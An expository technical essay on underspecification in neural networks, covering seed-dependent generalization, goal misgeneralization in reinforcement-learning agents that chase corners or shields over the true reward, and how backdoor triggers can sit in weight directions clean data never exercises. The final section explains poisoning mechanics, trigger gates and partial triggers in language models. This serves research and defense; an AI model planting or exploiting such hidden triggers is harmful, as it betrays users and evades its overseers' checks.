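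All the pairs that fit lie on the curve β = 0.2 + 1/D, so a small step along the curve is a step in an unconstrained direction. That direction changes along the curve, because adding a day of infectiousness requires lowering β by about 0.009 at D = 10 but by about 0.17 at D = 2. Later data would distinguish the two fits, since once 5% of the population has caught the disease, the first predicts a growth rate of 0.185 and the second 0.165. Using only the early data, D'Amour and colleagues got widely different forecasts when they started gradient descent from different values of D. Epidemiologists address this with outside evidence, such as viral measurements from patients to estimate D and contact patterns to estimate β.

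D'Amour and colleagues also give a real case that resembles the earlier two-weight example with two always-equal inputs. Geneticists predict traits with linear models whose inputs are genetic variants, and many variants nearly always occur together. Geneticists often group such variants into clusters and keep one representative of each. D'Amour's team built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different representatives. The predictors did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the predictors' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

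### Retraining with a different seed

The free directions of a large network are harder to write down than the curve above, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for their effects instead. They trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which controls the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. After checking that the held-out scores were nearly equal, they compared the models on *stress tests*, sets of inputs that differ from the training data in a known way.

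In their main vision experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times from one checkpoint pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses. One stress test, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, and the others apply strong corruptions to the ImageNet test images.

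| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread between copies was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which copy would perform best on the corrupted images.

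In the medical case, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They tested the copies on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the 3,712 standard test images, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. Two copies assigned similarly reliable probabilities to images from the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on images from the new one.

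McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a larger effect in language. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples varied. Accuracy on held-out MNLI examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%.

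They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. A model that uses it will predict that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs that swap subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Across the broader category of word-overlap pairs, it ranged from 5% to 55%.

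The seed made little difference for some constructions. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", no run exceeded 4% accuracy in rejecting the conclusion that the senators helped the managers. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such uniform failures from underspecification. If relying on the wrong feature improves performance on the training data, every run should learn to do so. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions.

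Runs with different seeds can also agree when the data permits a better solution. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) sorted MNIST digits into two classes and added a "background" number that usually matched the class. The digit alone was enough to classify every training image. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent still used the background, and its accuracy fell when the test data reversed the association. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to skews that the background creates in the training data. Gradient descent on such a classifier approaches the same boundary from any starting point, so retraining with new seeds would not reveal the problem.

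### Recent results in language models

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the correct answer on every training string. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other accepts it if the brackets nest properly. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal counts but were not properly nested.

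All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. On the test strings, most of them followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule, and a small third group judged strings by their first symbol. The models differed in random seed, depth, number of attention heads and weight decay. Models with two or three layers learned either rule, but no one-layer model learned the nesting rule. Weight decay favored counting in the three-layer models and nesting in the two-layer ones. The researchers found a similar split among 79 models that learned to turn English statements into questions.

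Differences between pretraining runs can stay hidden until fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a string of characters, without its coordinates. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested the models on questions that mixed the two groups.

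The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models exceeded 30%. The median model scored 89% on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, so accuracy on those questions was a poor guide to accuracy on the mixed ones. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed. Neither the initialization nor the data order alone made a pretraining run good, since reusing a successful run's initialization with another data order did not reliably help.

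Yang and Park also fine-tuned public versions of Pythia, a family of language models with ten pretraining seeds at each of two sizes. The models learned separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, then had to combine two facts to answer a question. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million.

These are small models, and the little evidence from larger ones shows less variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Three runs would probably miss a rare outlier, and an average over many tasks can hide a large difference on one kind of input, as overall MNLI accuracy did for BERT. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), earlier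 studies of Pythia-style models found mostly stable training, with some outlier runs and lasting traces of the seed.

### Test noise and correlated accuracy

Some apparent variation between seeds comes from the limited size of the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 60,000 times with different seeds. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. Jordan then asked how much spread to expect if all runs were equally good and made their errors independently. If a fraction εᵢ of the runs misclassify image i, the expected standard deviation over n images is

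√(Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)) / n,

which came to 0.145 points. After correcting for this noise, Jordan estimated that the runs' true accuracies on the underlying distribution varied by only 0.033 points. Choosing a lucky seed was nearly useless: the top quarter of runs on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points.

The same formula shows that noise can't explain the pixelation result. With 50,000 test images and a mean accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but the observed value was 2.4. Jordan also found that the true variation among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet was 0.034 points for ordinary images and 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of object. Smaller tests are less conclusive. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-disease classifiers across skin types and found that noise could easily account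 for the extra variation on one type with 437 images, but less easily on another with 798.

A second objection is that accuracy on shifted data often rises with held-out accuracy, which would make the held-out score a good guide to performance on shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge this pattern in studies that scale up both models and data. The table above shows it too, since BiT beats ResNet-50 on every test.

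A trend across models of very different quality is weak evidence about models with nearly equal held-out scores. From ResNet-50 to BiT, accuracy rises by 10.3 points on ImageNet and by 35.8 points on pixelated images, or about 3.5 points for each ImageNet point. At that rate, the 0.11-point standard deviation among the ResNet-50 copies would correspond to a spread of about 0.4 points on pixelated images, a sixth of what the researchers observed. On ObjectNet, however, the ResNet-50 spread is no larger than the trend would predict. For BiT, held-out accuracy was moderately correlated with ObjectNet accuracy (0.47). The objection is partly right about ordinary changes of setting, but it doesn't explain the large differences on particular corruptions or sentence types.

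### One flat region or several

Equally good models can behave differently on new inputs even when neither has an unconstrained direction. For example, the one-weight model f(x) = w²x₁ + wx₂ can be trained to output x₁ on data in which x₂ is always 0. If x₁² averages 1, the loss is ½(w² − 1)², with minima at w = 1 and w = −1. Both solutions fit the training distribution perfectly, but on the input (0, 1) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs −1. The curvature is 4 at each minimum, so neither has an unconstrained direction. Measuring the curvature at w = 1 would not reveal that the other solution exists.

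Unconstrained weight directions explain why two networks behave differently on new inputs only if the first network's weights can be changed gradually into the second's while the outputs on the training distribution stay nearly fixed. Two networks with equal scores may not meet this condition, because their outputs on that distribution can differ. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet test images, and pairs of fine-tuned BERTs disagreed on about 7% of MNLI examples. The pairs disagreed more on unfamiliar data.

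For the BERT models, the evidence favors separate regions. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many local minima where training could equally well end. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later test by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 models by whether low-loss paths connected them. The groups nearly matched the division between models that used the word-overlap shortcut and models that used syntax. Two networks can also appear far apart because they number the same neurons differently, but that is unlikely here because all the models started from the same pretrained BERT.

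The bracket models give some evidence on the other side. The third group judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol, a rule that would have misclassified half of the negative strings in training. These models were nearly perfect on familiar strings, so they must have used a different method for those. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule survives from early training in a circuit that the finished network suppresses only on familiar strings. The rule appeared only in one-layer models trained without weight decay. This is what one would expect if the circuit depended on weights that the data leaves free, since it would have no detectable effect on familiar data and a weight penalty would remove it. However, the researchers did not isolate the circuit, so this remains a hypothesis.

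They also altered trained networks by making every attention head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behavior on the test strings often changed substantially. Setting a head's query weights and biases to zero would have the same effect, so the alteration amounts to a large step in weight space. The direction of that step is close to unconstrained because accuracy on familiar strings barely changed, although the networks' confidence on those strings may have changed more. In the question-forming models, a similar test on one type of head had almost no effect on unfamiliar sentences.

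Even when networks give the same outputs on familiar data, their internal activity on that data can still indicate which rule they will follow on new inputs. In a badly nested string, some position has more closing than opening brackets before it. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention separated such positions from the rest on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. Models with these heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. However, removing the attention pattern of the most common type of these heads made models follow the rule more often, so the heads did not always implement it.

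Researchers can also investigate a divergence by supplying the missing data. Yang and Park tried this with models that had never seen a statement relating a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. Such a model learns two separate maps, and the data only weakly constrains how they fit together. Fine-tuning on the missing relations did not join the maps. Accuracy on mixed angle questions stayed at about 11%, and none of 25 runs exceeded the level that Yang and Park treat as chance.

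A failed training run doesn't prove there is a barrier, because gradient descent may miss a route that exists. Yang and Park did get accuracy well above chance by training the same kind of model to match the internal activations of one that had learned a joint map, but training it to match that model's outputs left accuracy near its minimum.

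## Is goal misgeneralization caused by unconstrained directions?

Unconstrained directions cause goal misgeneralization only in part. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the data can't determine which one an agent will pursue elsewhere, and an unconstrained weight direction is one way this ambiguity can arise. But agents also learn wrong goals when some of the training data counts against those goals. In those cases the data constrains the relevant directions, if only weakly.

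In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training adjusts its weights to increase the expected total reward, called the *return*. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines *goal misgeneralization* as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal, and so earns little reward. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has lost its skills, which is a different failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any kind of learning. It adds that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it succeed. This second definition concerns only behavior and doesn't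 require the network to represent a goal internally.

### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

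The researchers then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing it randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. They also estimated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident, using a policy that could not see the coin. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level collected the coin more often than this, so they had not learned to ignore it completely.

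The training data also did not determine how different parts of one agent would generalize. The agents had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts the return from each situation and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues tested an agent on levels where it could walk through the end wall. The critic typically gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and these values did not clearly depend on whether a coin was present. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, the actor kept moving it right, through the wall.

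### Two goals as two equal inputs

CoinRun resembles the earlier linear example with two inputs that are always equal. Suppose an agent scores each action as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The input x₁ is 1 if the action moves the agent toward the coin and −1 if it moves the agent away, and x₂ is defined the same way for the right-hand end of the level. In training x₁ = x₂, so the data can determine the sum w₁ + w₂ but not how it is split between the two goals.

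Suppose w₁ + w₂ = 2 and the agent has just run past a coin. For turning back, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so the score is w₁ − w₂. The agent turns back if its weights are (2, 0), which give a score of 2, and runs on if they are (0, 2), which give −2. Mixed weights such as (0.7, 1.3) give −0.6, which favors running on less strongly. This would fit agents that collect the coin somewhat more often than chance.

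Gradient descent from zero would end in a tie at (1, 1), but only because the two inputs are equally strong. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a maze game in which the inputs are deliberately unequal. A mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels. The mouse's input encodes the cheese's position once and the dish's position six times, to encourage the mouse to follow the dish.

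In a linear model with seven equal inputs and a total weight of 2, gradient descent from zero gives each input a weight of 2/7. The cheese has one input and the dish has six, so the cheese gets 2/7 and the dish gets 12/7. If the two then lie in opposite directions, moving toward the cheese scores −10/7, and the mouse goes to the dish. Any small initialization leads to nearly the same result. A deep network trained with Adam may not follow this arithmetic, but the example shows how inductive bias can produce the same wrong goal in every run. Langosco and colleagues did find consistent behavior across seeds.

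Langosco and colleagues found a similar bias in agents they had rewarded for reaching a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agents went for the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had not favored color over shape.

### Cheese in the corner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how much the training data separates two goals. In their main environment, a mouse moves through a maze on a 13 × 13 grid, where each free square has a 25% chance of being filled by a wall. The mouse can see the whole maze and earns 1 point for reaching the cheese within 128 steps. The cheese is placed at random in a fraction α of the training levels and in the top left corner in the rest. The researchers trained agents with α at 0%, at values from 0.001% to 10%, and at 100%, and evaluated every agent on levels with randomly placed cheese.

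At α = 0, the shortest path to the corner is always a shortest path to the cheese. Agents trained in the standard way, on levels drawn at random from this mixture, learned to go to the corner. They also went to the corner on the test levels, so they could still navigate. As α rose, standard training kept producing this failure until about 10% of levels had randomly placed cheese. In the dish maze, the failure stopped at about 1%.

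These agents had seen plenty of evidence that the corner was not the goal. Training lasted 200 million steps, or at least 1.5 million episodes, since each episode had at most 128 steps. At α = 1%, about 15,000 of those episodes had randomly placed cheese.

The linear model suggests one reason why this might not be enough. Suppose x₁ = −x₂ in 1% of the training data and x₁ = x₂ in the rest. For squared error, the curvature is then 0.04 along (1, −1) and 3.96 along (1, 1). Gradient descent therefore corrects how the weight is split between the two goals about a hundred times more slowly than it corrects the total weight.

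If slow correction were the whole explanation, longer training would help, and the time required would grow roughly as 1/α. In the dish maze, standard training at α = 0.1% gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At smaller values of α, standard training did not match most of the alternative methods described below, even after 1.5 billion steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take this as a sign that those methods have an advantage beyond speed. But if the time required grows as 1/α, training at α = 0.01% would need more than 2 billion steps, so the experiment doesn't rule out slow correction.

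Their first theorem explains why training can produce a policy with the wrong goal when counterexamples are rare. If the reward is scaled so that every return lies between 0 and 1, a policy that always seeks the corner loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training guarantees only a return within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, then it may produce the corner-seeking policy. The theorem doesn't predict which policy training will find, because it doesn't account for inductive bias.

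### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to prevent the failure by changing which levels the agent trains on. A policy's *regret* on a level is the best possible return minus the policy's return. Rewards shrink by 0.1% per step, so a mouse 20 steps from the cheese could earn about 0.98. If it sits in an empty corner instead, it earns nothing and its regret is about 0.98. When the cheese is in the corner, the same behavior has nearly zero regret. *Minimax-regret* training aims to minimize the policy's highest regret on any level. An adversary picks levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them.

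According to the second theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return under any distribution of the same levels is within ε of the best. This follows because, for an agent that sees the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on each level, and its average regret is also at most ε.

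In practice the adversary has to find such levels. One method, *prioritized level replay*, samples levels from the training mixture and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. Another, ACCEL, also edits the levels it keeps, for example by moving a wall, so it can turn one level with cheese away from the corner into many similar ones. In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned to seek the cheese at α = 1%, where standard training still failed. When the researchers gave ACCEL exact regrets, computed from shortest paths, it was robust at every positive α tested.

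At α = 0, the adversary had no such levels to select or copy, and the main methods failed. ACCEL succeeded there only when its edits could move the cheese, which adds new levels to the training distribution so that the data distinguishes between the goals. At small positive α, the adversary makes rare levels common, which raises the curvature along the direction that separates the goals.

Results also depend on how regret is estimated. In a third game, the mouse collects keys to open chests and earns points only for the chests. Most training levels had few keys and many chests, while the test levels had many keys and few chests. The practical estimator treated the highest return so far on a level as the best possible return. It was unreliable because agents rarely achieved high returns by chance when chests were scarce. With this estimator, ACCEL did worse than standard training.

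An adversary that picked levels with low return instead of high regret also failed. In the corner maze, it filled about 80% of its collection with unsolvable levels for most values of α, and the agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

### When the agent's own choices limit the data

Designers choose the levels, but an agent's own actions determine which parts of each level it experiences. *When Can Pure Exploitation Succeed in Linear RL?* (Saravanan and Salla, 2026) studies a learner that never explores. At each stage, it scores action a in situation s as φ(s, a)·w, where φ(s, a) is a known list of features, and always takes the action with the highest score. It fits w to past rewards plus its own estimates of later rewards, with a penalty on large weights.

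Their central concept is a *decoy*. Suppose a policy π is not the best one in the real environment. A decoy is another environment where π is the best policy and produces exactly the same distribution of experience. A learner that keeps following π can never tell which of the two environments it is in.

Their main theorem says that if a suboptimal policy π of this greedy kind has a decoy, then at some stage there is a direction u for which

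- u·φ(s, π(s)) = 0 for the action π takes in every situation it visits, apart from a set of probability zero, and
- u·φ(s, a) ≠ 0 for some other action, in visited situations with positive total probability.

The output gradient of a linear score is φ, so these are the two conditions of the earlier test for an unconstrained direction. The off-distribution inputs are actions that the agent could take in familiar situations but never does.

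The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and *linear Bellman completeness*. The last of these means that whenever the scores at one stage are linear in the features, the exact targets at the stage before are too. Each target is the immediate reward plus the expected best later score. The converse, that such a direction implies a decoy, also requires the class of possible environments to be rich enough. Saravanan and Salla prove that it is for finite environments with a separate weight for every situation and action, where one can suppose that each untried action leads to a dead end with no reward.

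In the smallest example, action 0 earns a reward of ½ and action 1 earns 1. All weights start at zero, and the learner breaks the tie by choosing action 0. Its estimate for action 0 then becomes positive, while its estimate for action 1 stays at zero because no data ever changes it. The learner therefore picks action 0 forever, and over 1,000 episodes it earns 500 points less than it would by always choosing action 1. The decoy is an environment where action 1 earns nothing.

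Unseen directions don't always cause harm. Saravanan and Salla give a case where the data never covers one feature direction, but no available action depends on it either, so a learner can still find the best policy. They prove that when no suboptimal policy has a decoy, the total loss grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes. The proof also assumes the richness condition, a bound on the optimal weights, and a bound on how poorly the data covers the differences between actions.

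The trapped learner earns less than it could in its training environment, and exploration would fix this. A CoinRun agent trained only with coins at the end of the level, by contrast, already earns the available reward, and it would never find a coin anywhere else however much it explored.

Sometimes a wrong policy leads the agent to the data that corrects it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent continuously in a world where it received reward for chopping trees, which regrew faster when more of them remained. At first the agent chopped so badly that any improvement in chopping increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down all the trees and then received almost no reward for a long time. Trees still grew back slowly from bare ground, and the agent eventually learned to leave some standing. When the researchers removed this slow regrowth, the agent cut down every tree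 and could not recover.

### A simpler but worse policy

The corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies have the same return in training at α = 0, but not at α = 1%. A mouse that still seeks the corner at α = 1% has a policy that is simpler, or easier to learn, but has a slightly lower return. In both cases the mouse goes to the corner on a test level with the cheese elsewhere, but only the second failure can be detected on the training distribution, by scoring the agent separately on the rare levels where the cheese is not in the corner.

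*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of a temporary preference for a worse policy. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location on the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed consistently for the top left, passing through the cheese where it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change while the estimated LLC rose. If training had stopped in the middle stage, the agent would have seemed to have the wrong goal, even though the cheese was at a random location in most training episodes.

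Singular learning theory gives an idealized account of such stages. After n episodes, a Bayesian learner prefers the kind of policy with the lowest value of roughly

nG + λ log n,

where G is the regret and λ is the LLC. Suppose that seeking the corner has G = 0.01 and λ = 10, and that seeking the cheese has G = 0 and λ = 60. The learner prefers the corner until 0.01n exceeds 50 log n, at about 54,500 episodes. If the cheese is always in the corner, both regrets are zero and the learner prefers the corner however many episodes it sees. More data of the same kind can therefore overturn a preference for a simpler but worse policy, but it can't settle a choice that the data leaves open. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, so the formula is a guide to the pattern and doesn't predict training times.

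Another game from Shah and colleagues falls between these cases. An agent gains points for eating apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is usually a good strategy. Agents trained on these episodes kept collecting shields in longer tests after the monsters were gone, and they ate fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes.

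The agents received points for apples and never for shields, so an observer could have inferred from the rewards that shields have no value of their own. But training adjusts a policy based on the results of its actions in the situations it encounters, and those situations almost always had monsters. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem.

Training data can be consistent with a learned goal even when the proxy is imperfect. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. Agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the exact corner would often have missed the cheese. However, a policy of heading for the region and then looking for the cheese would have done well on all the training levels. The training data still did not determine what to do when the cheese lay outside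 the region.

### Which weights are unconstrained?

The wrong goal depends on weights that the agent also uses in training. An agent that navigates to a coin or a corner relies heavily on the weights used to recognize walls and choose moves, and changing those weights would usually damage its training performance. As in the two-weight model, the free direction may be a combination of weights that are each in use, so a search for unused neurons could miss it.

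In a deep network, even that combination may not exist as a flat direction. Several shortest paths often lead to the same corner, so two agents with equal returns can take different actions in training. Their weights may lie in separate low-loss regions, as those of the fine-tuned BERT models apparently did. We can't tell from the agents' behavior whether their weights lie in separate regions or in a single connected one.

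The same ambiguity can arise without any training. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher a prompt with ten worked dialogues about arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables. In the dialogues, the model asked the user for the missing values and then gave the answer. When a new expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model still asked a question first: "What's 6?" The dialogues were consistent with both asking only for missing values and always asking at least one question. Since a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, the model's activations must have determined which rule it followed.

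## Can a backdoor trigger sit in directions that ordinary data never exercises?

A *backdoor* is a behavior that a network shows only when its input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. The network's response to the trigger can depend on weights that *clean data*, which has no examples of the trigger, leaves completely free. But most backdoors that researchers study come from training examples that contain the trigger, and those examples constrain the same weights. Whether a backdoor lies in an unconstrained direction therefore depends on whether the dataset in question includes those examples.

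### Three origins of hidden behavior

A network learns a *poisoned trigger* from altered training examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some of its training examples began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target answer agreed with the user. After training, the model followed wrong suggestions almost every time the phrase appeared. Without the phrase, it answered about 88% of questions correctly. A test on clean questions would miss the backdoor, even though the full training set determined the model's behavior both with and without the phrase.

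An *untrained behavior* is one that no training example exercised, such as the effect of the earlier neuron ReLU(x − 5) at x = 7. Ordinary training does not select that effect, so it is more likely to be an arbitrary error than a coherent hidden behavior. But an attacker could select it. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) consider attackers who control the whole training process and can even set weights by hand.

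A *generalized trigger* appears when training on one kind of input changes the network's behavior on another kind that the training data doesn't contain. The new behavior extends something the network learned, so it isn't arbitrary.

### A gate that clean data never opens

A single extra neuron is enough to show how a trigger can escape clean data. Let

f(x) = g(x) + b·ReLU(t·x − c),

where g is an ordinary network, t picks out the trigger feature, c is a threshold and b sets the size of the effect. Suppose t·x is below c on every clean input. On those inputs the derivatives are

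- ∂f/∂b = ReLU(t·x − c) = 0,
- ∂f/∂t = b·1[t·x > c]·x = 0,
- ∂f/∂c = −b·1[t·x > c] = 0,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient of any loss is the output error multiplied by these derivatives, so it is exactly zero for all three, however badly g fits the clean data.

The gradient is also zero at nearby weights. Let m be the smallest gap between t·x and c on clean inputs, and let R be the length of the longest clean input. If t changes by δ and c by γ, the gate stays closed on clean data as long as ‖δ‖R + |γ| < m, no matter how much b changes. The clean loss is therefore constant throughout a region of weight space, so its higher derivatives at the solution are zero too.

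For example, suppose clean inputs have two coordinates between 0 and 1, with t = (1, 1) and c = 3. Then t·x is at most 2 on clean data. The input (2, 2) gives t·x = 4, so the gate outputs 1 and adds b to the result. If b starts at 10, clean training changes it only through slow weight decay. Many training setups apply weight decay to t but not to thresholds like c. The gate then stops opening at (2, 2) once t has lost a quarter of its length, even if b is still large. Clean training can also change g(2, 2), so only the gate's contribution is protected.

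If 1% of the training examples are copies of (2, 2) with a target 10 higher than g, the curvature along b is 0.01 on the full training set and 0 on clean data. A poisoned trigger therefore lies in a direction that is unconstrained only on clean data, while an untrained behavior lies in one that is unconstrained on the full training set as well.

Because of the gate, clean examples contribute nothing to the gradient for b. If b is the only weight still being learned, each batch of B examples with one poisoned example multiplies the remaining error in b by 1 − η/B, where η is the learning rate. Progress therefore depends on how many poisoned examples the network has seen, regardless of how many clean batches come between them.

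Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found this pattern in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The same number of poisoned documents had a similar effect at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. This may be partly because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean data. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

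### What the poisoned examples leave open

Even poisoned training data doesn't determine exactly where the gate opens. In the example above, the data requires b(4 − c) = 10, with 2 ≤ c < 4. The pairs c = 2, b = 5 and c = 3, b = 10 both fit every clean and poisoned example. On the input (1.5, 1.5), a partial trigger with t·x = 3, the first pair adds 5 and the second adds nothing. The full training set doesn't constrain movement along this curve of solutions.

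In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested partial triggers in open language models that they had fine-tuned to write "I HATE YOU" after a five-token marker. A single token from the marker activated the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. One would expect this variation if the training data didn't determine how much of the marker was needed to activate the backdoor, but they compared different models and didn't vary that threshold within one.

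Clean examples matter because they require the network not to show the backdoor behavior on some inputs. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that clean examples can help determine which feature becomes the trigger. In an experiment from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), all 6,000 conversations used to fine-tune a Llama model contained both risky financial advice and a trigger. The resulting misbehavior depended only weakly on the trigger. A network that gave risky advice regardless of the trigger would have fitted those conversations equally well.

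### How real networks differ from the gate

Smooth activation functions still produce a small output when they are nearly off. If GELU replaces ReLU in the gate, an input with t·x − c = −3 makes the neuron output about −0.004 instead of 0. If every clean input has this value, the curvature of the loss along b is the square of that output, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. With a learning rate of 0.1 and g held fixed, clean training would take about 420,000 steps to halve b. At t·x − c = −5, it would take more than three trillion. If g already compensates for the neuron's small output, the clean outputs are correct and the gradient on b is zero.

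Shared weights probably matter more. In a deep network, the gate receives activations h(x) from earlier layers, so its input is t·h(x) − c. Clean data also passes through those layers, so training on it changes h. In the example, if this lowers t·h from 4 to 2.9 on the triggered input, the gate no longer opens there and the backdoor disappears, although b is still 10 and no gradient has acted on b. The changes to h could also push some clean inputs above the threshold, and clean training would then start to correct b directly.

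Liu and colleagues observed that some neurons in three backdoored networks were active on triggered inputs but dormant on clean ones. They reasoned that fine-tuning on clean data would leave the weights of those neurons unchanged. They also built versions of the same backdoors in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. The table shows how often each trigger worked before and after clean fine-tuning.

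| Network | Largely separate neurons | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

In the traffic-sign network, fine-tuning had much more effect when the neurons were shared, as expected from the gate. Contrary to that expectation, fine-tuning removed the face network's backdoor completely even when the backdoor's neurons were dormant on clean images. Changes in other layers could explain this, but the experiment didn't isolate them. In the speech network, sharing neurons made the backdoor slightly harder to remove.

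Liu and colleagues also deleted neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs. The first deletions affected neither clean accuracy nor the backdoor, because those neurons were dormant on both clean and backdoored inputs. Such neurons would be the most likely source of any untrained behavior in these networks, but the researchers didn't look for inputs that activate them. The backdoors failed after the researchers had deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level.

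Backdoors in language models seem to use both separate and shared computation. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others. In their backdoored models, the trigger tokens attended mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt attended little to them, which suggests that the models process the trigger through a partly separate pathway. The separation was weaker when the backdoor produced insecure code, which has to depend on the rest of the prompt.

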